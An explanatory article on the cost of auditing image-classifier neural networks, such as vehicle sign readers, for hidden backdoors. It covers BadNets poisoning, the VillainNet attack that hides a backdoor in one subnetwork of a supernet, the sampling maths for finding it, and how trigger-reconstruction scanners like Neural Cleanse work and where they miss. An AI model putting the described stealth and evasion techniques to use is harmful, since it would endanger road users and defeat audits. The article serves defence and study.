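# The cost of auditing AI models for hidden backdoors, and whether defences can be made practical for vehicles

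## What is a hidden backdoor, and what does an audit try to establish?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a trained machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker, an object in a scene, a weather condition or a sequence of events. The target label is the wrong output that the attacker wants when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model performs as its buyer expects. An audit is any examination of a finished model to determine whether it contains a backdoor.

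Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly correcting the network against labelled examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules down, so a reviewer can't look for a hidden instruction in source code. The auditor has to run the network or analyse its weights statistically, and both take computing time. That time matters a lot to vehicle manufacturers, who replace their models often and rely on them for steering and braking.

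### A stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the example that the field still uses to explain backdoors. They took a network that finds road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. To its training set they added photographs of stop signs altered to include a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and they labelled these "speed limit". On ordinary images, the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered photographs. When the yellow square was present, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger (here, the yellow square) for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and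 photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tests such a network on held-out photographs will find nothing wrong, for a reason that simple arithmetic makes plain. Let *q* be the share of test images that carry the trigger. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy on clean images + *q* × accuracy on triggered images.

In an ordinary test set *q* is zero, so the last term vanishes and the score is the same whether the network reads every triggered image correctly or gets every one wrong. A few triggered images would not help much either. If a test set of 10,000 images happened to include ten stickered stop signs, the backdoored network would misread about nine of them, while a clean one might misread one. The eight extra errors would lower the measured accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, but chance alone moves the score by about 0.3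 points. A larger test set only helps if it contains more triggered images, and the tester does not know what the trigger looks like.

Some side effects don't show up in the averages. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and in a version with a picture of a bomb as the trigger it fell to 76.3%. Someone who could compare these networks with the same network trained honestly could have noticed the drop. The buyer Gu and colleagues have in mind has no such network, only a minimum accuracy that the delivered model must meet. Such side effects also aren't dependable. A third version, with a flower as the trigger, scored 90.2% on clean images, slightly above the honest network, and misread 93.7% of the stop signs with the flower sticker.

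### How a backdoor gets in

The attacker needs some influence over the model before it reaches its user. This could be control over part of the training data, over the model's parameters or over the source code of the training software, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Poisoned data is the most common route in the research literature, but someone who can edit the finished weights doesn't need to poison the training data. An attacker can also change the network's architecture, though a buyer can check that against published designs fairly easily.

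Each route requires a person or a firm with access. Modern developers start from public datasets and models that others have trained, and no single organisation can vet all of that material. An employee already has the credentials that an outsider would have to steal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) discusses both dangers at length. It is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid teams to detect backdoors in models that evaluators had prepared. The report also states that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that the programme's detectors found no coordinated attack among the models in public repositories. This is limited reassurance, because those detectors miss some backdoors and a dormant backdoor causes no incident to investigate.

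### Adversarial examples and ordinary faults

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered so that an honestly trained model misclassifies it. An attacker using adversarial examples has to find a weakness that training happened to leave in the model, and use whatever pattern exploits it. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the pattern freely, as Gu and colleagues point out, and can pick one that a passer-by would ignore. However, this attacker must act twice, first during the model's development and again to put the trigger in front of the camera.

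An ordinary fault, such as poor accuracy on signs at dusk, occurs on ordinary inputs, so it lowers the test score if the test includes them. Crude poisoning that makes a model worse overall also lowers the score, and NIST describes it as usually detectable from standard performance metrics.

These categories overlap in practice. A network can learn a shortcut by accident, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit it much as if someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans; they are called natural backdoors here. The TrojAI evaluators tried to separate the categories by training their test models to high accuracy and hardening them against adversarial examples, but detectors still raised alarms over ordinary misclassification. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A manufacturer deciding whether a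 model is safe to ship should want to know about strong natural backdoors too, but one about to accuse a supplier of sabotage needs evidence of intent, which a scan of the model cannot provide.

### What the auditor has to work with

What an audit can find, and how much it costs, depends on what the auditor can access. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 published backdoor defences and describes a range of access levels. A white-box defender has the model's architecture, weights, training procedure and training data, while a black-box defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as having the weights without the data. A carmaker that trains its own networks has close to white-box access, but one that buys a sealed perception unit may be able to do little more than query it.

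| What the auditor has | What it makes possible | The usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Comparing outputs over many inputs | No view of the weights, so no direct way to compute which change to an input would alter the output |
| Weights | Working backwards from an output to a possible trigger; statistical analysis of the weights | Suppliers may treat weights as trade secrets |
| Clean data | Measuring normal accuracy; trying candidate triggers on realistic inputs | The auditor must trust the data's origin |
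| Training data | Looking for the poisoned examples themselves | Often unavailable, or too large to inspect |
| Reference models | Learning how clean and backdoored models differ | Someone has to train them, and they must resemble the model under audit |

An auditor who lacks one of these resources can partly make up for it with others. *ArcGen* (2025) presents a detection method for auditors who can query a model but don't have its weights. It assumes instead that they know the general distribution of the training data and can train clean and backdoored models for comparison. Such substitutes can take a lot of computation. NIST notes that one well-known detector of this family requires thousands of purpose-trained models before it can test a single suspect model.

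*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) instead describes a method that needs no image data. The auditor sends inputs directly into the network's head, the final part that turns internal features into class scores, and examines the resulting scores. The auditor does not need the head's weights, but does need access to the middle of the network, which a sealed product would not normally allow.

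### What counts as an answer, and what it costs

Such an audit checks whether the model contains a backdoor and, if so, which output the attacker chose. Some methods also try to recover the trigger, which engineers can then test. A negative result applies only to the triggers, outputs and configurations that the auditor examined. Configurations matter for supernets, which are single sets of weights from which a system can select many smaller networks while it runs. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that an attacker can confine a backdoor to one of these networks.

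An audit can go wrong by passing a backdoored model (a false negative) or flagging a clean one (a false positive). The false positive rate deserves more attention than it tends to get, because backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 holds a backdoor, a scan that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will flag about 51 models in every 1,000, of which about 50 are clean. Each alarm then leads to an investigation, a delayed release or a discarded model.

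TrojAI eventually ranked its detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The measure is convenient for comparing methods, but a manufacturer can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it uses to block a release.

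Researchers measure the computation an audit needs in several units, including forward and backward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A backward pass works back from the output to find how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the result, and as a rule of thumb it takes about twice as much computation. Searching for an unknown trigger by trying every possibility with forward passes takes too long. A patch of three by three pixels, with eight possible colours for each pixel, has about 134 million possible forms. At 1,000 forward passes a second, trying them all in one position on one image would take 37 hours, and real triggers can be larger, sit elsewhere or have no fixed shape. Practical scans therefore use backward passes to guide the search, or look for indirect signs of a backdoor.

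The computation needed for a whole audit is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip on which most neural networks run. Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the papers in their review report execution time. Their own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 GPU-days, or roughly one and a half GPU-hours each. This average is not a reliable estimate for an audit, because it includes defences that act during training and excludes runs that timed out. Three of the defences failed to finish within ten hours in some settings.

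The cost of an audit also includes engineers' time, which is harder to count and easy to overlook. Abad and colleagues used about 78% of their computing credits on the experiments they report and the rest on implementation and preparation. In TrojAI, teams had to do significant work each time they moved a detection technique from one kind of model to another, such as from images to text. A manufacturer with an unusual network will probably have to pay engineers to adapt a technique before it can run the first scan.

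### Learned models in a vehicle

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical software of a self-driving car as a sequence of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, drivable areas and the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. A backdoor in the sign classifier would sit in perception, and the later modules would act on its error even if they worked correctly. Newer designs, labelled "end-to-end", couple or merge these stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded because it covers systems that still have considerable internal structure. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture a few years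 ago, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo (2026) also favours fewer and larger learned models, but rejects a single network from raw pixels to steering commands because engineers could not easily see how it reaches decisions. An auditor can check the intermediate results of a modular system, such as the label on a sign, but may have only the car's final movement to check in a fully merged one.

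### What changes once the model is on the road

A deployed model runs on the computer inside the car. NVIDIA rates its DRIVE AGX Thor, a current vehicle computer, at up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second within 350 watts. Perception, the merging of sensor data and decision-making have to share that capacity, since NVIDIA expects all of this processing to happen onboard. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds, and a runtime defence, which checks each input while the car is driving, has to keep up. A scan that takes hours should run in a data centre before the model's release.

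The limits of the onboard computer also affect which model the auditor should examine. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains large "teacher" models and uses them to train smaller "student" models, which are efficient enough to run in the car. The student is a different network with different weights, so it could contain a backdoor even if an audit finds none in the teacher. The audit therefore has to include the version that ships.

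Manufacturers can replace that version by sending new software over the air to cars already sold. Every update that changes the weights gives an attacker another opportunity to insert a backdoor and makes the previous audit partly out of date. A three-week audit may suit yearly releases, but it cannot keep up with fortnightly ones unless the manufacturer scans several versions at once or repeats only part of the audit for each one.

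One audit can cover thousands of cars because they all run identical copies of the same file. An audit that costs $50,000 adds 50 cents per car across a fleet of 100,000. If the audit misses a backdoor, however, every car with that file will respond to the same trigger.

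## Why does the cost of a search grow with the number of configurations?

If a manufacturer sends its cars a supernet, each car can select from billions of smaller networks, or far more. These are called subnetworks, or configurations. A backdoor may work in only a few of them, so the auditor has to decide how many to scan. That number depends mainly on the share of configurations in which a scan would reveal the backdoor, and much less on how many configurations exist.

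### Why a vehicle might switch networks

A larger network usually recognises objects more accurately but takes longer to answer. This delay, called latency, matters more at speed because the car travels further while it waits: three metres in a tenth of a second at 108 km/h, compared with one metre at 36 km/h. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that slows down in a storm and uses a large, accurate network to cope with the poor visibility. When the storm clears, it speeds up and switches to a smaller, faster network. Traffic may be another reason to switch. *Subgraph Stationary Hardware-Software Inference Co-Design* (2023) gives the example of a car moving between sparse suburban streets and dense urban ones, and argues that no single fixed model suits such changing conditions.

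A car could get the same flexibility from several separate networks, but according to *SuperServe* (2023), the system must then either keep all of them in memory, which wastes space, or switch between them as it runs. *TIPS* (2023) compared switching between twelve separate networks with switching between twelve subnetworks of a supernet, using a desktop graphics card. Loading a separate network took 287 milliseconds on average, longer than eight frames from a 30-frame-a-second camera. Switching to another subnetwork of a supernet already in memory took 0.037 milliseconds. The descriptions of all twelve subnetworks filled only 1.9 kilobytes, because each one is a list of layer widths.

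These are good engineering reasons to consider a supernet, but Oygenblik and colleagues don't name any production car that uses one, and their storm example is hypothetical.

### Where the figure of 10¹⁹ comes from

*Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design that most supernet research builds on. Its subnetworks differ in depth (the number of layers), width (the number of features a layer computes) and kernel size (the side length of the patch a layer combines at each point of the image). The network has five units in a row. Each unit can have two, three or four layers, and each layer can have any of three widths and three kernel sizes.

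A single layer therefore has 3 × 3 = 9 possible forms. A unit with two layers has 9² forms, one with three layers has 9³ and one with four has 9⁴, so the number of forms for a unit is

9² + 9³ + 9⁴ = 81 + 729 + 6,561 = 7,371.

The choice in one unit does not restrict the choice in the next, so the whole design has

7,371⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ configurations.

Cai and colleagues round the number of networks to 2 × 10¹⁹. Each network can also run at 25 image sizes, from 128 to 224 pixels in steps of four, so there are about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations of network and image size.

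All of these networks fit into the supernet's 7.7 million weights because they share them. A two-layer unit uses the first two layers of the four-layer version, a narrow layer uses the most important channels of the wide one, and a small kernel uses the centre of a larger one, adjusted by a few extra weights. Training begins with the largest network and gradually adds the smaller ones. Because the weights are shared, changing one subnetwork's weights affects many others.

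Scanning every configuration is infeasible. If each scan took one second, a million GPUs working in parallel would need about 690,000 years, or about 690 years if they were a thousand times faster.

However, engineers can choose a design with far fewer configurations. *CompOFA* (Sahni, Varshini and colleagues, 2021) argues that most of the 10¹⁹ configurations are useless, because many are slower than equally accurate alternatives and many differ in latency by too little to measure reliably. Its design ties width to depth, so that a unit has two narrow layers, three medium ones or four wide ones. With kernel sizes fixed, each of the five units has three possible forms, which gives the supernet 3⁵ = 243 configurations. This smaller family offered an equally good trade-off between accuracy and latency, and took 493 GPU-hours to train, compared with 978 for the original design. At one GPU-hour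 per scan, an auditor could examine all 243 configurations on a single GPU in about ten days. A second version lets kernel sizes vary freely and has (3² + 3³ + 3⁴)⁵ configurations, or about 22 billion, which is again too many to search completely.

### What random sampling costs

An auditor who can't scan every configuration can scan some of them at random. Let φ, the detectable share, be the fraction of configurations in which a scan would reveal the backdoor. Each random scan then succeeds with probability φ. To find the average number of scans before the first success, call it *E*, note that the auditor always has to run one scan. With probability 1 − φ that scan finds nothing, and the auditor is back at the start. Hence

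*E* = 1 + (1 − φ)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/φ.

If a scan would reveal the backdoor in 1% of configurations, the search takes 100 scans on average.

This average is a poor basis for a budget. Some searches take much longer than the average, and a search of a clean supernet never reaches the success that would end it. The auditor needs to fix the number of scans in advance and accept a known risk of missing the backdoor. The probability that *n* random scans all miss is (1 − φ)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this must fall to 0.05, so

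*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − φ),

rounded up to a whole number. For small φ the result is close to 3/φ. At φ = 1% the auditor needs 299 scans, three times the average. Stopping at the average of 100 would leave a 37% chance of a miss.

Neither formula includes the number of configurations, so when φ is 1%, 299 scans are enough whether a supernet has 100,000 configurations or 10¹⁹. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The number of scans grows in proportion to the number of configurations only if the search is exhaustive. Sampling takes more scans only when φ is smaller.

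The size of the supernet still matters indirectly, because it limits how small φ can be. One infected configuration out of 243 is 0.4%, which is large enough to find by sampling. One out of 2.2 × 10¹⁹ is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which makes sampling as impractical as scanning every configuration. The auditor also doesn't know φ beforehand. After *n* scans with no finding, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that φ is below roughly 3/*n*.

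Imperfect scanners add to the auditor's work. Suppose φ counts every configuration in which the backdoor works, but the scanner detects it in only half of them. Each random scan is then half as likely to succeed, so the auditor needs about twice as many. False alarms also accumulate. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean networks and its errors are independent, 44 scans of a clean supernet have about a 90% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 748 scans produce about 37 on average. Subnetworks share weights, so their errors are probably not independent, and the actual totals could be quite different. Even so, an auditor who runs hundreds of scans needs a much stricter threshold for each one, or a quick way to check the alarms.

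### The VillainNet experiments

Sharing weights normally helps the auditor. When Oygenblik and colleagues planted a backdoor in a supernet by ordinary data poisoning, the trigger worked 99.7% of the time on average across 1,000 sampled subnetworks. When they poisoned only one subnetwork, the attack still succeeded more than half the time in a large fraction of the others. One scan of almost any configuration could expose a backdoor that spreads this way.

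VillainNet is a method for making φ small by retraining the supernet so that a chosen subnetwork responds to the trigger and the others do not. The retraining uses a penalty that can depend on how each of the other subnetworks differs from the chosen one in architecture, shared weights or the amount of computation it needs.

The researchers tested two supernets. One derives from MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for phones, and the other from ResNet, a larger and older design. They trained each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The trigger was a coloured square on the image. They attacked six subnetworks of different sizes for each combination of supernet and dataset, 24 cases in total.

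In 12 of the 24 cases, the attack success rate in the target subnetwork was 99% or higher. It was between 91% and 99% in ten more, and 80.7% and 75.0% in the last two. Both low results came from the mobile supernet trained on traffic signs, the combination that most resembles a vehicle's sign reader. Accuracy on clean traffic signs stayed around 94 to 96%, close to the 96% of a supernet without a backdoor. The backdoor was mostly absent from the other subnetworks that the researchers checked individually. But when they targeted the second-largest ResNet subnetwork on CIFAR-10, for example, the trigger also worked 72.3% of the time in the largest.

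They estimated φ using only the mobile supernet and the traffic signs. They attacked the smallest, a medium and the largest subnetwork, each with four variants of the method, and sampled 1,000 subnetworks in each of the twelve conditions. The table gives their counts. The values in the 95% column come from applying the formula above to those counts, and the last column gives the highest attack success rate they report among the sampled subnetworks.

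| Target | Basis of the penalty | Detectable, out of 1,000 | Expected scans | Scans for 95% confidence | Highest success rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | No distance measure | 10 | 100 | 299 | 65.4% |
| Smallest | Computing cost | 44 | 23 | 67 | 19.7% |
| Smallest | Architecture | 6 | 167 | 498 | 20.9% |
| Smallest | Shared weights | 13 | 77 | 229 | 18.3% |
| Medium | No distance measure | 46 | 22 | 64 | 82.1% |
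| Medium | Computing cost | 67 | 15 | 44 | 46.1% |
| Medium | Architecture | 32 | 31 | 93 | 37.7% |
| Medium | Shared weights | 28 | 36 | 106 | 38.6% |
| Largest | No distance measure | 43 | 23 | 69 | 44.9% |
| Largest | Computing cost | 66 | 15 | 44 | 8.5% |
| Largest | Architecture | 36 | 28 | 82 | 14.5% |
| Largest | Shared weights | 4 | 250 | 748 | 11.1% |

The widely quoted figure of 66 scans is the average of the twelve numbers in the "expected scans" column. Two conditions, with 167 and 250 scans, account for more than half of the total, and the median is about 30. Three of the twelve conditions have no distance measure, and the researchers present these as a weaker form of their attack. Excluding them raises the average to 71.

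The 95% column is more useful to an auditor. It ranges from 44 scans when φ is 6.7% to about 750 when φ is 0.4%. An auditor who ran 66 scans would find the backdoor 99% of the time in the first case but only 23% in the second.

### What "detectable" meant in these experiments

Oygenblik and colleagues showed each sampled subnetwork images with the attacker's own trigger, rather than running a backdoor scanner, and measured how often it gave the attacker's chosen label. A subnetwork counted as detectable if this success rate exceeded the average for a clean supernet, 3.34%, by more than two standard deviations of the success rate across the sample.

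A real auditor has neither the trigger nor, in most cases, a clean copy of the same supernet. This matters a great deal because many of the "detectable" subnetworks barely responded to the trigger. In the condition that targeted the largest subnetwork and based the penalty on the amount of computation, the threshold works out at about 4%. Sixty-six subnetworks exceeded it, but the highest success rate in the sample was only 8.5%. Someone who knows the trigger can tell that a 5% success rate is higher than 3.34%, but a scanner that has to discover the trigger would probably find very little in a network that responds to it only 5% of the time.

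The number of subnetworks counted as detectable is also an unreliable guide to which attack a scanner would find more easily. For the smallest subnetwork, the variant without a distance measure had a success rate of up to 65.4% in other subnetworks, but only ten counted as detectable. The computing-cost variant had a success rate of at most 19.7% in other subnetworks, but 44 counted as detectable. This can happen because a few strongly infected subnetworks increase the standard deviation, which raises the threshold and excludes the weaker ones.

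Suppose that a blind scanner, one without the trigger, flags a configuration only when the trigger works on it at least half the time. In the nine conditions with a distance measure, none of the success rates in the table's last column reaches 50%, so this scanner would have found nothing in any of those samples. Zero findings in 1,000 configurations are consistent with any φ below about 0.3%. The expected number of scans would then be more than 330, and the data would set no upper limit. A scanner that analyses the shared weights directly might do better, because it might not need to select the right configuration. Oygenblik and colleagues conclude that existing detection methods fall short against their attack, but they did not test any of those methods on it.

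The estimate of φ also seems to vary between runs of the attack. An appendix to the full version of *VillainNet* (2025) reports samples of 100 subnetworks each for the computing-cost variant at several settings. The samples had between 0 and 13 detectable subnetworks, and three had none. One of these three matches a condition in the main experiments, where 66 of 1,000 subnetworks were detectable. If φ had been 6.6% both times, a sample of 100 would have had no detectable subnetworks only about once in 900 attempts. More likely, retraining produced a supernet with a different φ.

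The appendix also reports that, at the strongest stealth setting, training failed completely for the largest target and reduced both accuracy and attack success for the smallest. An attacker who uses this method therefore can't make φ as small as desired just by increasing that setting.

The *VillainNet* (2025) software archive is public, so other teams can check these results. Oygenblik (2025), in *VillainNet Presented at CCS25*, reports that the conference's evaluators gave the software their badge for reproducible results. A team with a blind scanner could also use the archive to measure the φ that matters to an auditor.

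### How many configurations did the tested supernet have?

Oygenblik and colleagues write that a supernet in their evaluation can have as many as 10¹⁹ subnetworks, which is the count for the original Once-for-All design. They also write that they did not change Sahni and colleagues' implementation of the mobile supernet, and the standard version of that design has 243 configurations.

The true number may lie in between. The study gives a width and a depth for each of the five units in its six target subnetworks, but no kernel sizes. One of the six combines a medium width with only two layers, which Sahni and colleagues' rule does not allow. If width and depth can vary independently in each unit while kernel sizes stay fixed, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 configurations.

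The sampling formulas work for any of these numbers, but the best search strategy could change. If there are only 243 configurations, the auditor can scan every one once, which takes about a third as many scans as the 748 random scans in the hardest condition.

### Is sixty-six times the cost too much?

Georgia Tech's announcement of the study said that detection would take 66 times more computing power and time, which "is not feasible, according to the researchers". The study itself uses "infeasible" to describe an exhaustive search of up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks. Exhaustively searching a supernet of that size is infeasible, but sampling 66 of its subnetworks takes far less computation.

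The total GPU time depends on how long a single scan takes. At one GPU-hour each, 66 scans would occupy one GPU for less than three days. The 748 scans of the hardest condition would take a month on one GPU or about four days on eight, since the scans can run in parallel. Even the largest audit in the table would take less GPU time than the 978 GPU-hours Sahni and colleagues needed to train the original Once-for-All design. A manufacturer that can afford to train a supernet can therefore afford this search too, at least for a major release.

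Computing time becomes a serious obstacle if scans are slow or φ is much smaller than the study's measurements suggest. If each scan took 24 GPU-hours, the 748-scan audit would take about two years on one GPU. With eight GPUs it would still take about three months, far too long for fortnightly updates.

Finding the first good candidate for a trigger takes the most computation in a search. Once the auditor has one, some of the remaining work takes less. Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of 16,000 subnetworks on 10,000 images each in 40 GPU-hours, or nine seconds per subnetwork. At that speed, an auditor could try one suspected trigger on 1,000 configurations in two and a half GPU-hours.

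Other statements in the announcement also go further than the experiments. It describes an attack that is almost certain to succeed and gives the attacker control of the vehicle, such as a hijacked taxi. The researchers tested image classifiers on two standard datasets, where a successful attack produced a wrong label. They did not test a vehicle, a video feed or any software that plans a route or steers. Georgia Tech also suggests that rainfall could trigger the backdoor. In the study's storm scenario, the weather determines which subnetwork runs, but in the experiments the coloured square still had to appear in the image. The announcement also warns that the problem can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, although the attack only makes sense against a system that switches between subnetworks.

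### The attacker's dilemma

A backdoor confined to one configuration is hard to find, but it also works only when the car uses that configuration. If a million cars each picked a new configuration at random 30 times a second, day and night, any particular one of the 2.2 × 10¹⁹ configurations would come up in the fleet about once every 23,000 years, for a single camera frame. The trigger would also have to be in view at that moment.

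Oygenblik and colleagues point out that an attack on exactly one subnetwork has almost no chance of running when the attacker wants it to. They introduced the distance measures partly to let the backdoor spread to similar subnetworks, which makes it more useful to the attacker but also easier for an auditor to find. The computing-cost variant, which infects subnetworks of similar speed, left 59 detectable subnetworks per 1,000 on average, compared with 15 for the variant based on shared weights. An attacker who wants the backdoor to cover a range of driving conditions therefore gives the auditor roughly four times as many chances to find it.

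The attacker can avoid this trade-off by learning how the car chooses its configurations. A practical system would use a rule to choose from a short list of good networks, like the twelve in *TIPS*, rather than pick at random from 10¹⁹. If the attacker knows that one network on the list runs in every storm, a backdoor in that network alone would be active in every storm. Random sampling from the full supernet would almost certainly miss it, because it would be in such a tiny share of the configurations.

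This version of the attack requires detailed inside knowledge of the selection rule. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that the attacker can reconstruct the rule from the vehicle's software, and they list the difficulty of doing so as a limitation. The manufacturer could also unknowingly disable the backdoor by changing the rule in a later update. The manufacturer already has the list of possible configurations, so if the car can only ever use twelve, the auditor can cover them all in twelve scans.

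## How do scanners reconstruct a trigger, and what does one scan cost?

Even a network with only one configuration has far more possible triggers than anyone could test. At 1,000 forward passes a second, the eight-colour patch of three by three pixels from the earlier example takes 37 hours to test in one position. On a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the images in CIFAR-10, the patch fits in 30 × 30 = 900 positions, and testing them all takes nearly four years. Black-and-white patches would take under eight minutes, because each position has only 2⁹ = 512 of them. Ordinary image files, however, allow 256³ colours per pixel, or about 16.8 million, and the count becomes

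900 × (256³)⁹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁶⁷.

That covers only one size and shape of patch. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes brute force as often infeasible because there are so many combinations. The number of labels doesn't add to the total, since one forward pass returns a score for every label.

### How gradients replace guessing

Trigger reconstruction starts from the model and works backwards to a pattern that would activate a backdoor. Most later scanners build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, or compare their results with it. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, set out its equations. The scanner stamps a candidate trigger on a clean image *x* with the formula

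stamped image = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*.

The pattern *p* holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the original pixel alone, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the scanner has 4,096 numbers to adjust, 3,072 in the pattern and 1,024 in the mask. They all vary smoothly, so a single backward pass can guide how to adjust them all.

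For a suspected target label *t*, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

−(average probability of *t* on the stamped images) + λ × (sum of the mask's values).

The first term falls as the network gives the stamped images higher scores for class *t*. The second keeps the mask small, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the scanner could cover every stop sign with a complete speed-limit sign. The scanner adjusts the 4,096 numbers slightly, stamps the images again and repeats until the network classifies most images from the other classes as *t*. Xiang and colleagues stopped when this share reached 80%.

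The auditor doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so Neural Cleanse runs one optimisation for each label and compares the sizes of the resulting masks. Making a network classify every kind of sign as a speed-limit sign normally requires changing a large part of each image. If an attacker has trained the network with a backdoor that targets that label, changing a small patch is enough.

### The outlier test on a sign classifier

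GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, has 43 classes, so a scan of a classifier trained on it produces 43 masks. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual each mask is by its distance from the median size. It divides this distance by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of all 43 distances:

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The scanner reports a backdoor when a mask is unusually small and its index is above 2.

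Suppose the median mask covers the equivalent of 60 pixels and the MAD is 10. The threshold is then 60 − 2 × 14.8, or about 30 pixels. A label whose mask covers nine pixels has an index of 3.4, so the scanner reports it as the target, but a label with a 35-pixel mask has an index of 1.7 and is not flagged.

The threshold of 2 corresponds to roughly 95% confidence for one label, but the scanner applies it to each of 43 labels. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent and followed a bell curve, at least one would fall below the threshold in about 63% of clean models, or 21% for models with ten classes. Xiang and colleagues ran four versions of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean ten-class networks and found false positive rates from 4% to 28%. Their own detector corrects for the number of comparisons by calculating how likely the most extreme result would be in a clean model. At its standard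 setting, it raised no false alarms on the same 25 networks.

Comparing mask sizes across classes doesn't work when there are too few classes. A network that only distinguishes "pedestrian" from "no pedestrian" produces two masks, and with only two sizes there is no way to tell which is the outlier. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, judge each class separately instead. They find the smallest change that makes the network misclassify one image, then apply it to other images of the same class. In a clean network, the change usually fails on most of them. If it works on more than half on average, they report a backdoor. Judging classes separately also helps when an attacker has planted several backdoors, because a small mask is not an outlier when several others are small too.

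The reconstructed trigger often differs from the attacker's. In a 2020 test by Xiang and colleagues, the attacker's trigger was a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. The scanner recovered chessboards about a twelfth as strong, because that was enough to change the label. An engineer can use such a pattern to confirm that the network has a shortcut, but may not be able to tell from it what object or sticker the attacker plans to use.

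### When the backdoor affects only one class

An attacker may want a trigger that makes a model misread stop signs as speed-limit signs but doesn't affect other signs. Neural Cleanse can miss this backdoor because it looks for a pattern that works on images from every class. In the 2020 comparison, Xiang and colleagues planted a faint chessboard trigger in 50 ten-class networks. In 25 of them, the trigger worked on images from all nine other classes, and Neural Cleanse found every backdoor. In the other 25, the poisoned images came from only one class, and Neural Cleanse found only four of the backdoors. A search of every pair of source and target classes found 23 of those 25, but it can detect only faint changes to an image, not visible objects.

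Searching pairs raises the number of optimisations from K to K(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 optimisations instead of 43. The total cost can nevertheless stay the same. Let N be the number of clean images per class and T the number of steps in each optimisation. Xiang and colleagues count two backward passes per image per step. Neural Cleanse uses images from K − 1 classes at every step, whereas each pair search uses images from one class:

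Neural Cleanse: K optimisations × T steps × 2(K − 1)N = 2NTK(K − 1)

Pair search: K(K − 1) optimisations × T steps × 2N = 2NTK(K − 1).

With 43 classes, ten images per class and 1,000 steps, the pair search and Neural Cleanse both need about 36 million backward passes. On an NVIDIA Tesla M60, the pair search took 698 seconds per ten-class network. Neural Cleanse took 912 seconds because finding one pattern that works on nine classes usually takes more steps. A 43-class network has about 20 times as many pairs as a ten-class one, so if nothing else changed, the pair search would take about 3.9 hours and Neural Cleanse about 5.1 hours.

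*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states instead that the computation grows with K for the first kind of search and with K² for the second. Both accounts are right, because they rest on different assumptions about the images. Shen and colleagues give every optimisation a batch of the same size, so a pair search of 43 classes takes 42 times as much computation as a search of single labels. An auditor looking only for backdoors that work on every class can also make this saving by showing the network a mixed sample of images at each step instead of all of them.

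Using fewer images also reduces the computation needed for the pair search. Xiang and colleagues used 100 per class in their main experiments, but detection was already above 80% with ten and levelled off above 25. Going from 100 to 25 would cut the number of backward passes by three-quarters if the number of steps stayed the same.

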